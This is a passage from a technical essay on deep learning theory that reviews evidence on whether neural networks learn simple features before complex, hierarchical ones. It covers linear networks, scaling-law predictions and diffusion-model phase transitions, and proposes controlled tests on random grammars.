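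The hidden layer changes the order of learning, but the network can still represent only linear functions, so it can't move from linear to non-linear ones. The layers also learn at the same time, because in the exact solution each pattern has the same strength in both matrices at every moment. The network does learn broad categories first. One could still call its early function simpler, since it contains fewer patterns, but no pattern is built out of another.

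The 2013 simulations used 32 items at the ends of a five-level binary tree, with 1,000 properties. The formula approximated the learning curves of both a linear network and a tanh network well. Saxe and colleagues caution that the match for the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

### Why the broad distinction can come later

Broad categories come first in these trees because their patterns are stronger. Suppose we add two properties that are +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The singular value of the canary–salmon pattern rises from 1 to √5, or 2.24, so the network now learns it before the animal–plant pattern. Saxe and colleagues give similar cases in which middle or fine categories come first because their members differ greatly from those of neighbouring categories. A hierarchy in the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network learns it from the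 top down.

These calculations assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Photographs meet neither condition, which also affects the order in which features are learned. In *Principal Components Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) studied very wide deep linear networks and found that the weights converge fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, regardless of the labels. A direction with a hundred times the variance converges about a hundred times as fast.

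Hacohen and Weinshall also examined non-linear convolutional networks, which tend to learn images in a similar order even when their architectures differ. Whitening the data, which gives every direction the same variance, weakened this shared order but did not eliminate it. The shared order also appeared in linear networks, which cannot progress to more complex functions. When a network relies on coarse patterns early in training, the reason may partly be that these patterns account for most of the variation between pixels.

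### Linear answers first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared non-linear networks during training with linear classifiers to find out whether the networks learn simple functions first. They measured how much information the network's prediction gives about the label, and how much of it remains once the linear classifier's prediction is known. The difference between these two amounts is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. Comparing accuracy would not be enough, because two equally accurate classifiers can be right about different images.

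One task was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80 per cent of the network's performance. A random classifier with equally informative predictions would have explained 31 per cent. Later in training, the amount of performance that the linear classifier explained levelled off and did not fall, even when the network fitted every training image.

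The 80 per cent figure somewhat overstates the support for the hypothesis, because several linear classifiers perform equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best fitted the network at that moment. They found the same behaviour without this choice on their other tasks, which have a single best linear classifier. As they note, the result does not mean that the network itself is linear early in training, since its decision boundary may be complicated in places where few images lie.

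In a second experiment, which went beyond linear functions, Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on the same task and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The two-layer network could explain nearly all of the deep network's early performance, and the four- and six-layer networks explained its progress for longer. The explained share at the corresponding point was 72 per cent for the six-layer network, against 40 per cent for a random classifier of equal accuracy. The phases were less distinct for four and six layers than for two.

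This is good evidence that a deep network first gives answers that a shallower one could have given. But it concerns only the network's outputs, so it doesn't show that the later, more complex function uses features from the earlier one.

### Averages, then correlations, then the rest

Another way to measure simplicity is by which image statistics a network uses. The simplest statistic is the average value of each pixel in each class. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are more complex, and statistics that involve three or more pixels are more complex still.

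In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) made increasingly faithful artificial copies of CIFAR-10. For the crudest copy, they drew the images in each class from a Gaussian distribution that matched only the mean and covariance of the real class. They made two more faithful copies with image generators. They then trained the same 18-layer residual network on each copy, starting from the same initial weights, and tested it on real photographs.

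| Training images | Same accuracy on real photographs as a network trained on them |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copy | for about 50 steps |
| Copy from a generative adversarial network | for about 1,000 steps |
| Copy from a diffusion model | for about 2,000 steps |

The Gaussian copy is an adequate substitute for the real images for only about the first 50 steps, or 6,400 images at 128 per step. Gaussian samples have no reliable sharp contours, so during those steps the network gains nothing measurable from edges in the usual sense. It therefore starts with statistics simpler than edges, which are the first level of the textbook hierarchy.

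The same pattern appeared in several other architectures, including a vision transformer, and in a network that had already been trained on ImageNet. However, the copies don't isolate each order of statistics in turn. No distribution can match the data's statistics up to the third order and have none of higher order, so the researchers had to rely on generators, whose images differ from photographs in many ways.

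Refinetti and colleagues also show that this progression can occur without the learned function becoming more complex. They trained a single unit to separate two classes of points. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout training, but the line's direction depended first on the class averages, then on the covariances and finally on higher-order statistics.

### What happens to the early knowledge

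Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they altered each image just enough to give its class the averages and covariances of another class. A network that relied on those statistics would assign the image to the other class. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network did so for more than 40 per cent of the altered images after 1,024 training steps, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Simpler edits mainly changed the distribution of each pixel separately, which can leave a dog easily recognisable to a person. These edits had their greatest effect after 512 steps.

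Another test used images generated to have the correct low-order statistics for a class and as little other structure as possible. The CIFAR-10 versions look nothing like aeroplanes or cats to people, but the networks classified many of them correctly early in training. Accuracy peaked earlier, and at a lower level, on images that had only the right single-pixel statistics than on images that also had the right covariances.

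By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, the networks had become less sensitive to these statistics, and their accuracy on the artificial images often fell below 10 per cent. This seems to conflict with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain what they learned from the linear phase. The two results are compatible if a network still classifies the easy photographs correctly but does so in a different way. The early function would then have been replaced by a better one rather than becoming a component of it. The hierarchical account requires at least some early features to survive as parts of later ones, and neither experiment examined the networks' internal features to check whether they do.

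### Do the lower layers settle first?

The best-known evidence on layers comes from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, who compared each layer during training with the same layer at the end. Single units are hard to compare, since a layer can spread the same information over its units in many ways. Their method instead works on the whole layer:

1. Record every unit's response to a set of images, at both points in training.
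2. For each point, keep the combinations of units that account for 99 per cent of the variation in the responses.
3. Find the weighted sums of those combinations that match best between the two points, and average their correlations. A result of 1 means a perfect match.

In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input generally approached their final state first, with the exception of the very top layers.

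Part of this pattern could come from the measure. Suppose the first layer applies 3 × 3 filters to a colour image, so each filter takes 27 numbers as input. If 27 of the filters are linearly independent, those numbers can be recovered from the filters' outputs before the non-linear function is applied. Any two such layers would match perfectly if the method kept all directions, even if one had random weights and the other was fully trained. The measure can therefore make a first layer appear fully trained when it has learned hardly anything.

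A higher layer's responses depend on all the weights below it as well as its own. Suppose the weights in ten layers all change at the same rate and stop at the same time, and each layer's unfinished changes reduce the match between current and final responses by a tenth. The match would be 0.9 in the first layer and about 0.35 in the tenth, so the lower layers would seem to converge first even though all ten finished learning together.

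Raghu and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they call freeze training, that doesn't depend on the similarity measure. They first trained all the layers together, then froze them one at a time from the bottom up. In a ten-layer network, for instance, the third layer stops changing after 30 per cent of the training time. This avoids nearly half of the weight updates, and in their experiments it seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

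So the lower layers can stop training early without harm, at least on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that freezing lower layers can reduce accuracy by almost ten percentage points, because their frozen layers had never trained together with the layers above. In freeze training, each layer first receives corrections from the whole network. Together, the two experiments suggest that the lower layers need those corrections early in training but not all the way through.

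Freeze training shows that the lower layers don't need to change later in training, but not that they would change little if left unfrozen. Nor does it explain why a lower layer might settle early. Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer is Learning Faster?*, also find that lower layers tend to converge faster. They attribute this to flatter minima, where the error changes less sharply around these layers' final weights, making their gradients more stable from step to step. They report that lower layers tend to learn the slowly varying parts of the target and higher layers the rapidly varying parts. This would link the order in which layers converge to the order in which functions are learned, though only as a tendency in the networks they trained.

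Lower layers may instead stop changing early because the gradients reaching them fade as the error falls. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that it is unclear whether these layers stop because they have reached a good state or because the gradient no longer reaches them. If the gradient is the cause, stopping early would not mean that a lower layer's features were ready for the layers above to build on.

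### Following features through language-model training

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model has checkpoints, which are copies saved at many points in training. They generated one kind of artificial text in which each token appeared with its usual frequency, regardless of its neighbours, and another in which each token depended only on the one before it.

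The models' loss on the first kind of text reached its early minimum before their loss on the second did. Both minima came within the first few hundred steps, after which the loss rose until about step 1,000. In the larger models it then fell again, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from the context. Changing the random initial weights had little effect.

The models learn which tokens are common before they learn which tokens follow which, but they are not building a complex feature from simple ones. A table of which token follows which can replace a table of frequencies without using it. The order may only reflect how much each table reduces the error early in training.

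*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features inside the model. A crosscoder learns one shared list of features from the internal activity of several checkpoints, so the same feature can be identified in each. For two checkpoints, the method compares how strongly a feature contributes to reconstructing the activity of each. A score near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the earlier checkpoint, and a score near 1 means it belongs mainly to the later one. The paper also measures how much a feature matters for the model's correct behaviour.

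These scores can show when a feature appears during training, but testing whether simple features are learned before complex ones also requires knowing which features depend on which. Neither the scores nor the Pythia losses establish whether composite features in language models appear after their parts. Finding that they do would only modestly support the account, because a feature that depends entirely on others cannot work before they do. It would be more informative to find that the parts reduced the model's error before the composite feature existed, which is what the staircase theorems rely on.

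## Quantitative tests on text and images, and what a decisive test needs

Researchers have also used hierarchical data models to make predictions about real text and images. A successful prediction supports the hierarchical account only if data without a hierarchy would behave differently, so each result needs a comparison with a non-hierarchical source.

### How much context a training set unlocks

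In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart adapt the Random Hierarchy Model to language. They hide the last symbol of each string and train a network to predict it from the others. The last symbol correlates most strongly with symbols that share its parent, and the correlation weakens as the closest shared ancestor moves up the tree, because more random choices separate the two symbols.

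In a finite sample, noise hides the weak correlations, so the network should gain nothing from symbols beyond a certain distance. With v symbols per level, m rules per symbol and groups of s, the correlations at level ℓ emerge at about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

training strings. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the first three thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million. The loss of transformers trained on such grammars fell in steps near these sizes.

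In natural text the correlations decay smoothly, roughly as t^(−β) at a distance of t characters. With P training examples, sampling noise falls as 1/√P, so detecting a correlation at distance t takes a P proportional to t^(2β). Cagnetta and Wyart counted pairs of characters in a collection of Shakespeare's lines and found β to be about 1.4. Doubling the usable context should therefore take about seven times as many examples (2^2.8).

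They tested this by training three-layer transformers with context windows of different lengths. Each learning curve should flatten once the training set is large enough for the network to use its whole window. The curves did flatten, and they collapsed onto one another when rescaled with the exponent 2.8. Wikipedia articles gave a similar collapse. The exponent comes from counting characters, independently of the networks. However, the theory did not predict how fast the loss falls before it flattens, so Cagnetta and Wyart took that rate from the learning curves.

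The argument needs correlations that weaken with distance, but not a hierarchy. Suppose a text had no words or phrases, and each character depended directly on earlier characters, whose influence faded as a power of the distance. Noise would hide the distant correlations in the same way, and the curves should flatten at the same sizes.

### Predicting a scaling exponent for language models

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the missing rate by measuring a second property of the text. The conditional entropy H_n is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when the previous n tokens are known. They assume that it approaches its limit as n^(−γ), and then reason as follows:

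1. A training set of P tokens reveals correlations up to a distance n* proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
2. A model that makes full use of those n* tokens has a loss of about H_(n*), which exceeds the limit by an amount proportional to (n*)^(−γ).
3. The excess loss therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

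| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | about 42 times as much |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | about 136 times as much |

Transformers trained from scratch on these texts had learning curves with slopes close to the predictions. On WikiText, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured slope overlapped the predicted range regardless of how many of the eight points were fitted. On TinyStories, it overlapped for fits to up to the first ten of the twelve points. Getting this close without adjusting a constant to match the slopes is a considerable achievement for a theory of language models. The WikiText prediction is loose, though, because its range of exponents means that halving the excess loss could take anywhere from 65 to 390 times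 as much data.

The test has three further limits. First, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because text contains too many different long contexts to count. The choice of network probably matters little, since several architectures gave consistent values, as did infini-gram, which looks up matching passages and has no layers. Second, the correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond, and the prediction uses only the first. Third, even with the largest training sets tested, models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can have context windows of more than 100,000.

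The formula does not refer to a tree, so it predicts the same exponent for any text with the same β and γ. A hidden hierarchy can produce both power laws, but other things may too. Power-law learning curves are even weaker evidence of a hierarchy. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) obtains them from a model with fixed random features, provided the data's spectrum follows a power law. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues that finds such curves for random walks on graphs, where the data have no explicit power law.

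The hierarchical account is more relevant to the second step of the derivation, which assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the tokens within reach. A learner that treated each context separately could not do this, because the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore expect kernel methods, shallow networks and n-gram models (tables of which token follows each short sequence) to have worse exponents. For a GPT-2-style transformer, they confirmed that the loss with up to 12 tokens of context approaches its limit faster than the overall learning curve falls.

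The expectation about shallow learners comes from artificial grammars. Measuring the exponents of shallow and deep networks on the same text would test it directly, and if the exponents were equal, depth would not explain the scaling law. The exponent may also depend on the network's architecture as well as the text. On simple hierarchical data, convolutional networks can do better than the theory allows because they apply the same weights at every position.

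### Adding noise to an image and removing it

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, add noise to a photograph for t of the model's T steps and then let the model remove it. Only details change when t is small, but when t is larger, a leopard may come back as a wolf with similar eyes and ears.

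They explain this with the Random Hierarchy Model. An ideal denoiser that knows the rules starts with some belief p in the correct value of each visible symbol, and works its way up the tree. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the average belief in the correct symbol one level up is about

p′ = (p² + 0.007(1 − p²)) / (p² + 0.25(1 − p²)).

If p starts at 0.35, the beliefs at the next levels rise to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.47, approaching certainty. If p starts at 0.25, they fall to 0.23 and 0.21, approaching the chance level of 1/32. The boundary between these two outcomes is at about 0.29. In a deep tree, a little more noise can therefore make the class unrecoverable, even though the low-level symbols change only gradually. The boundary exists only if sm/v^(s−1) is below 1, because the rules must exclude enough combinations for errors in a symbol to be corrected using its neighbours.

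To test this on ImageNet, the researchers regenerated 10,000 photographs, fed the originals and the new versions to a trained classifier, and compared the activity in each layer. Similarity at the output dropped sharply near t = T/2, but in the early layers it declined smoothly. Beyond the transition, similarity was higher in the early layers than at the output, as the model predicts.

As a control, they repeated the procedure on two Gaussian clusters, which have classes but no hierarchy. The class again changed abruptly, at about 0.6T, but the similarity in the hidden layers followed that of the output, and the curves did not cross. An abrupt change of class is therefore no evidence of a hierarchy, though a crossing of the curves is more specific evidence of one.

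Even the crossing has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose every image had a class and an independent colour scheme, and the colours survived more noise than the class did. Early layers that responded to colour would then stay similar after the class had changed, even though no part of the image was made of smaller parts. The Gaussian clusters do not rule this out, because they have no second feature like colour. The test also assumes that the layers of a trained network correspond to the levels of the image, which is part of what the hierarchical account has to establish. The theory also could not predict the value T/2, since nobody knows the equivalent of v, m and s for photographs.

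Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, instead measure which parts of the data change together. They add up the correlations between changes at all pairs of positions, including each position with itself, and divide by the sum of the variances. This ratio is 1 if all positions change independently and 5 if they change in perfectly correlated blocks of five. In the Random Hierarchy Model, the ratio peaks at the class transition, because a change in a high-level symbol affects the whole block below it.

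Real data showed such a peak too. In WikiText passages, the peak came with about 60 per cent of the tokens masked, when correlations extended over seven or eight tokens. In ImageNet photographs divided into 7 × 7 patches, it came at 0.6 to 0.7T, around the point where the class changes. For a Gaussian random field, which has long-range correlations but no hierarchy, the correlation length kept growing until t = T.

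This is the best evidence so far that a hierarchical model describes something in real data that a simpler model does not. But it excludes only one simpler model, and the position of the peak was not predicted. In the grammar that the researchers simulated with masking, the peak came at about 0.3T.

### What researchers have to fix before training

The scaling exponent is a precise prediction that does not depend on a hierarchy, while the diffusion results are more specific to hierarchies but mostly qualitative. A decisive test would need a prediction that is both precise and specific to hierarchies. It would also have to show that complex features depend on simpler ones, and that building them this way takes fewer examples than the alternatives. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues published ten open directions for the theory of deep learning, five of which concern parts of such a test.

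| Open direction | What the test lacks without it |
|---|---|
| Solvable models of deep, non-linear learning | Sample thresholds derived from ordinary training |
| A theory that captures natural data | A measure of hierarchy in photographs and text |
| A formal definition of features | A rule for deciding whether a network has learned one |
| Scaling exponents predicted in advance | A numerical prediction that holds across realistic settings |
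| Measures of similarity between networks | A way to tell whether two networks have learned the same features |

A solvable model of deep, non-linear learning would have to combine the non-linear training dynamics of deep linear networks with the non-linear functions that kernel methods can learn. Simon and colleagues know of a few special cases that do so, but no general framework. Another problem is that whether large models seem to converge on the same internal representations depends heavily on the similarity measure.

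Even the basic definition of a feature is unsettled. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (2025) reports no consensus on what feature learning means, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts two common usages. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks use "feature" for a component, such as a direction in a layer's activity, that corresponds to a concept people understand. This usage is informative but seldom precise. Theorists often say that a network learns features when its neural tangent kernel changes during training. That criterion is precise but does not identify what the network has learned.

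Other proposals try to measure the features themselves. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) treats a feature as a direction and scores, from 0 to 1, how far it has a dimension of the layer to itself. The paper notes that one usually does not know which features to look for. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) offers what it calls a first attempt at a definition based on whether the learned features reduce estimation error. This definition is closer to the cost claim because it connects features to how well a network learns from limited data.

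A test does not need a definition that works for every network, only one that nobody can change after seeing the results. When the data come from a known grammar, the following would do. A layer has a feature for a hidden symbol if some set of directions in its activity meets three conditions:

- The activity changes when a different symbol replaces the hidden one.
- It stays the same when the same symbol produces a different group of symbols below it.
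- Altering it changes the network's later computation in the way the grammar prescribes.

Cagnetta and Wyart have already measured the first two in convolutional networks trained on four-level grammars. The networks began to meet both for symbols at successively higher levels of the grammar near the predicted sample sizes.

A decisive test also needs a way to measure the hierarchy without a network. In a random grammar, grouping synonyms by counting is enough. With 16 symbols and four rules for each, the 64 pairs that occur at the lowest level should fall into 16 sets of four with matching statistics. There would be no reason to expect such sets from a source without hidden symbols.

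The rivals need equally careful definitions. A fair kernel method is the network's own linearisation, which keeps the features the network had at its initial weights. Telgarsky's lecture slides, *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, list as an open problem a general proof that trained networks need fewer examples than this linearisation. One case where they are known to need fewer is a two-layer network that learns the product of two inputs. A shallow rival should have as many weights as the deep network and get as much tuning, or its failure could have causes other than its lack of depth. Gradual refinement, in which successive layers only sharpen a first guess, can produce the same accuracies as composition, so the test has to intervene on the network to distinguish them.

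### Causal abstraction and its main weakness

Causal abstraction is a way of checking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, computes u = x_1x_2 and w = x_3x_4, and outputs uw. It outputs 1 on the input (1, 1, 1, 1). On (1, −1, 1, 1), u is −1. If we run the algorithm on the first input but set u to its value from the second, the output becomes −1.

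To make the same exchange in a network, the researcher runs it on both inputs, copies the part of the hidden activity that supposedly represents u from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output becomes −1. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such exchanges that give the right result. To test whether a complex feature depends on a simple one, the researcher can exchange the simple feature and check both the complex feature and the output.

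Information about u may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activity into new coordinates. They exchange some of these coordinates and then reverse the map. Most studies use linear maps, assuming that networks represent features as directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the method is uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map aligns the two perfectly. When a layer's activity is different for every input, for example, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute u and w itself, and store them in separate coordinates. The exchange then succeeds because the map has done the computation that the network was supposed to do.

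This also happens in practice. With non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, in a task that requires choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models that were too small to perform the task. Linear maps avoid the problem but may miss features that a network represents in a more complicated way. Other researchers have shown that several algorithms can match the same network, so a match does not prove that the proposed algorithm is the only description.

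These weaknesses make causal abstraction risky as an exploratory tool, but a planned test can reduce them. Researchers can choose a simple class of maps in advance, fit each map on some inputs and test it on others, and repeat the procedure on untrained networks and with wrong algorithms. The comparison with untrained networks is especially useful because Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect match becomes simpler as training proceeds.

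### A test on data with a known hierarchy

A test could use random grammars with four levels, a vocabulary of 16 symbols at each level, and four rules per symbol, each replacing it with two symbols from the level below. Each string would then be 16 symbols long, and the network would have to predict the last one. This is a better test than predicting the class because it gives a separate threshold for each level.

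Cagnetta and Wyart's formulas give the predictions below. The fourth column shows how many different sequences a lookup table would have to store, so a learner that treated each sequence as a separate case would need at least about that many examples.

| Level | Earlier symbols in reach | Predicted examples | Distinct sequences | Average candidates left for the last symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
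| 1 | 1 | 85 | 64 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 22,000 | 260,000 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 350,000 | 17 billion | 1.3 |

At the first two levels, a lookup table needs about as many examples as a learner that discovers the hidden symbols, so only the third and fourth levels can distinguish the two. This seriously limits the existing measurements on two-layer networks, which used grammars with two levels.

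The predicted numbers of examples come from a heuristic argument, and Cagnetta and Wyart say that no proof connects them to gradient descent. Different architectures also need different multiples of these numbers, so the fair procedure is to set the multiple from the second level and then predict the levels above it. With m rules per symbol, each level should take m² times as many examples as the one below. For m = 4 that factor is 16, so a network that reached the second level at 4,000 examples should reach the third at 64,000 and the fourth at about a million. Grammars with three and five rules per symbol should give factors of 9 and 25.

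The test needs two controls. One comes from *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024), which studies sequences generated by similar trees and removes the upper levels by "filtering". Filtering draws the symbols at a chosen level independently of one another, given the top symbol. Each symbol keeps its original dependence on the top symbol, and the generation process below the chosen level stays the same. Filtering a four-level tree at its middle level preserves the statistics of each block of four symbols but removes the rules for combining blocks. Networks should therefore still reach the first two thresholds. An exact inference algorithm can be used to calculate how much they could gain from the rest of the string.

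Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that transformers trained to identify the top symbol closely approximate this algorithm. As a network trained on unfiltered data, its predictions first resembled the algorithm's predictions for heavily filtered data, then those for less and less filtered data. The network therefore learned progressively longer-range structure in order of tree level, which supports the order claim on this kind of data.

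Filtering also weakens the correlations between distant symbols, so a theory based on correlations alone would predict a similar effect. The second control should therefore preserve these correlations without using hidden symbols. It would be a source in which each pair of symbols occurs at each pair of positions as often as in the grammar, but which is otherwise as random as possible. If networks improved as much on this source as on the grammar, correlations between pairs would be enough to explain the learning curves.

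On all three sources, the researchers would train transformers with one, two, four and eight layers, adjusting the widths so that all had the same number of weights. They would add the linearisation of the deepest transformer and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Repeating everything on about ten random grammars would show how much the results depend on the particular rules.

For the interventions, researchers would fit a linear map to detect each hidden symbol, using strings that contain only some of its synonyms. They would then swap a low-level symbol between two strings that contain the other synonyms. The network's representation of the symbol above it should change as the rules require, and its prediction of the last symbol should match exact inference for the altered tree.

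The following results would count against the account:

- The number of examples needed for each further level does not grow by a factor of about m². The quantitative theory would then be wrong, even if the networks learned the hierarchy in some other way.
- A network with one hidden layer, or the linearisation, reaches the third and fourth levels with about as many examples as the deep networks. This would refute the cost claim for these data.
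- The deep networks predict well, but exchanging symbols works no better than in untrained networks. They would then have found a solution that does not use the hidden symbols, or they would represent them in a form that linear maps cannot detect.
- Removing the low-level symbols from the early layers leaves the higher ones intact. The higher features would not depend on their supposed parts.
- In a single network during training, higher symbols become usable before the lower symbols beneath them, which would contradict the order claim.

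The second result would be the most damaging because it concerns the reason for using deep networks. A failure by the shallow networks would be less conclusive without a lower bound.

### When nobody knows the hierarchy

Natural text has no list of hidden symbols, so the thresholds, controls and interventions all need substitutes. Grammars of the kind used here describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages, and Sclocchi and colleagues say it is unclear how well such structure captures meaning. Natural language is also too irregular for synonyms to form clean sets with identical statistics.

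Sentences in which linguists have marked the phrases can substitute for the hidden symbols. The marks do not come from a neural network, and they suggest interventions. For example, if a model has a feature for noun phrases, replacing one noun phrase with another of the same type should not change the features that depend only on the type. But linguists disagree about the correct parse trees, and several algorithms can match the same network, so the test should compare rival trees and include a description that uses no trees.

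Researchers can imitate filtering by shuffling the sentences within each document, which keeps the structure inside sentences and destroys most of the structure above the sentence level. They could then measure β and γ on the shuffled text and predict a new learning curve before training anything. However, exact inference is impossible for natural text, so nobody would know the best achievable loss, and researchers would still have to estimate γ from trained models or by a rougher method such as compression.

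A theory could also make separate predictions for many texts with different values of β and γ, which would be less likely to all hold by luck than just two predictions. To test the hierarchical account and not just the theory of correlations, the experiment would have to include shallow networks and n-gram models, with a numerical prediction of how poorly they will do. Cagnetta and colleagues predict that such learners will do worse but give no exponent for them.

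A negative result would also be harder to interpret for a language model than for a network trained on a random grammar. The grammar's hidden symbols are certainly in the data, so a network with no feature for one of them has failed to learn it, but a language model may lack a feature for a certain kind of phrase because the phrase is not a useful unit for predicting text. Cagnetta and Wyart cite experiments in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation, and neither recurrent networks nor transformers consistently learned the hierarchical one. Researchers would therefore need to show from the text alone that the hierarchy predicts something a flat description does not, before they could count its absence from a network as a failure to learn.
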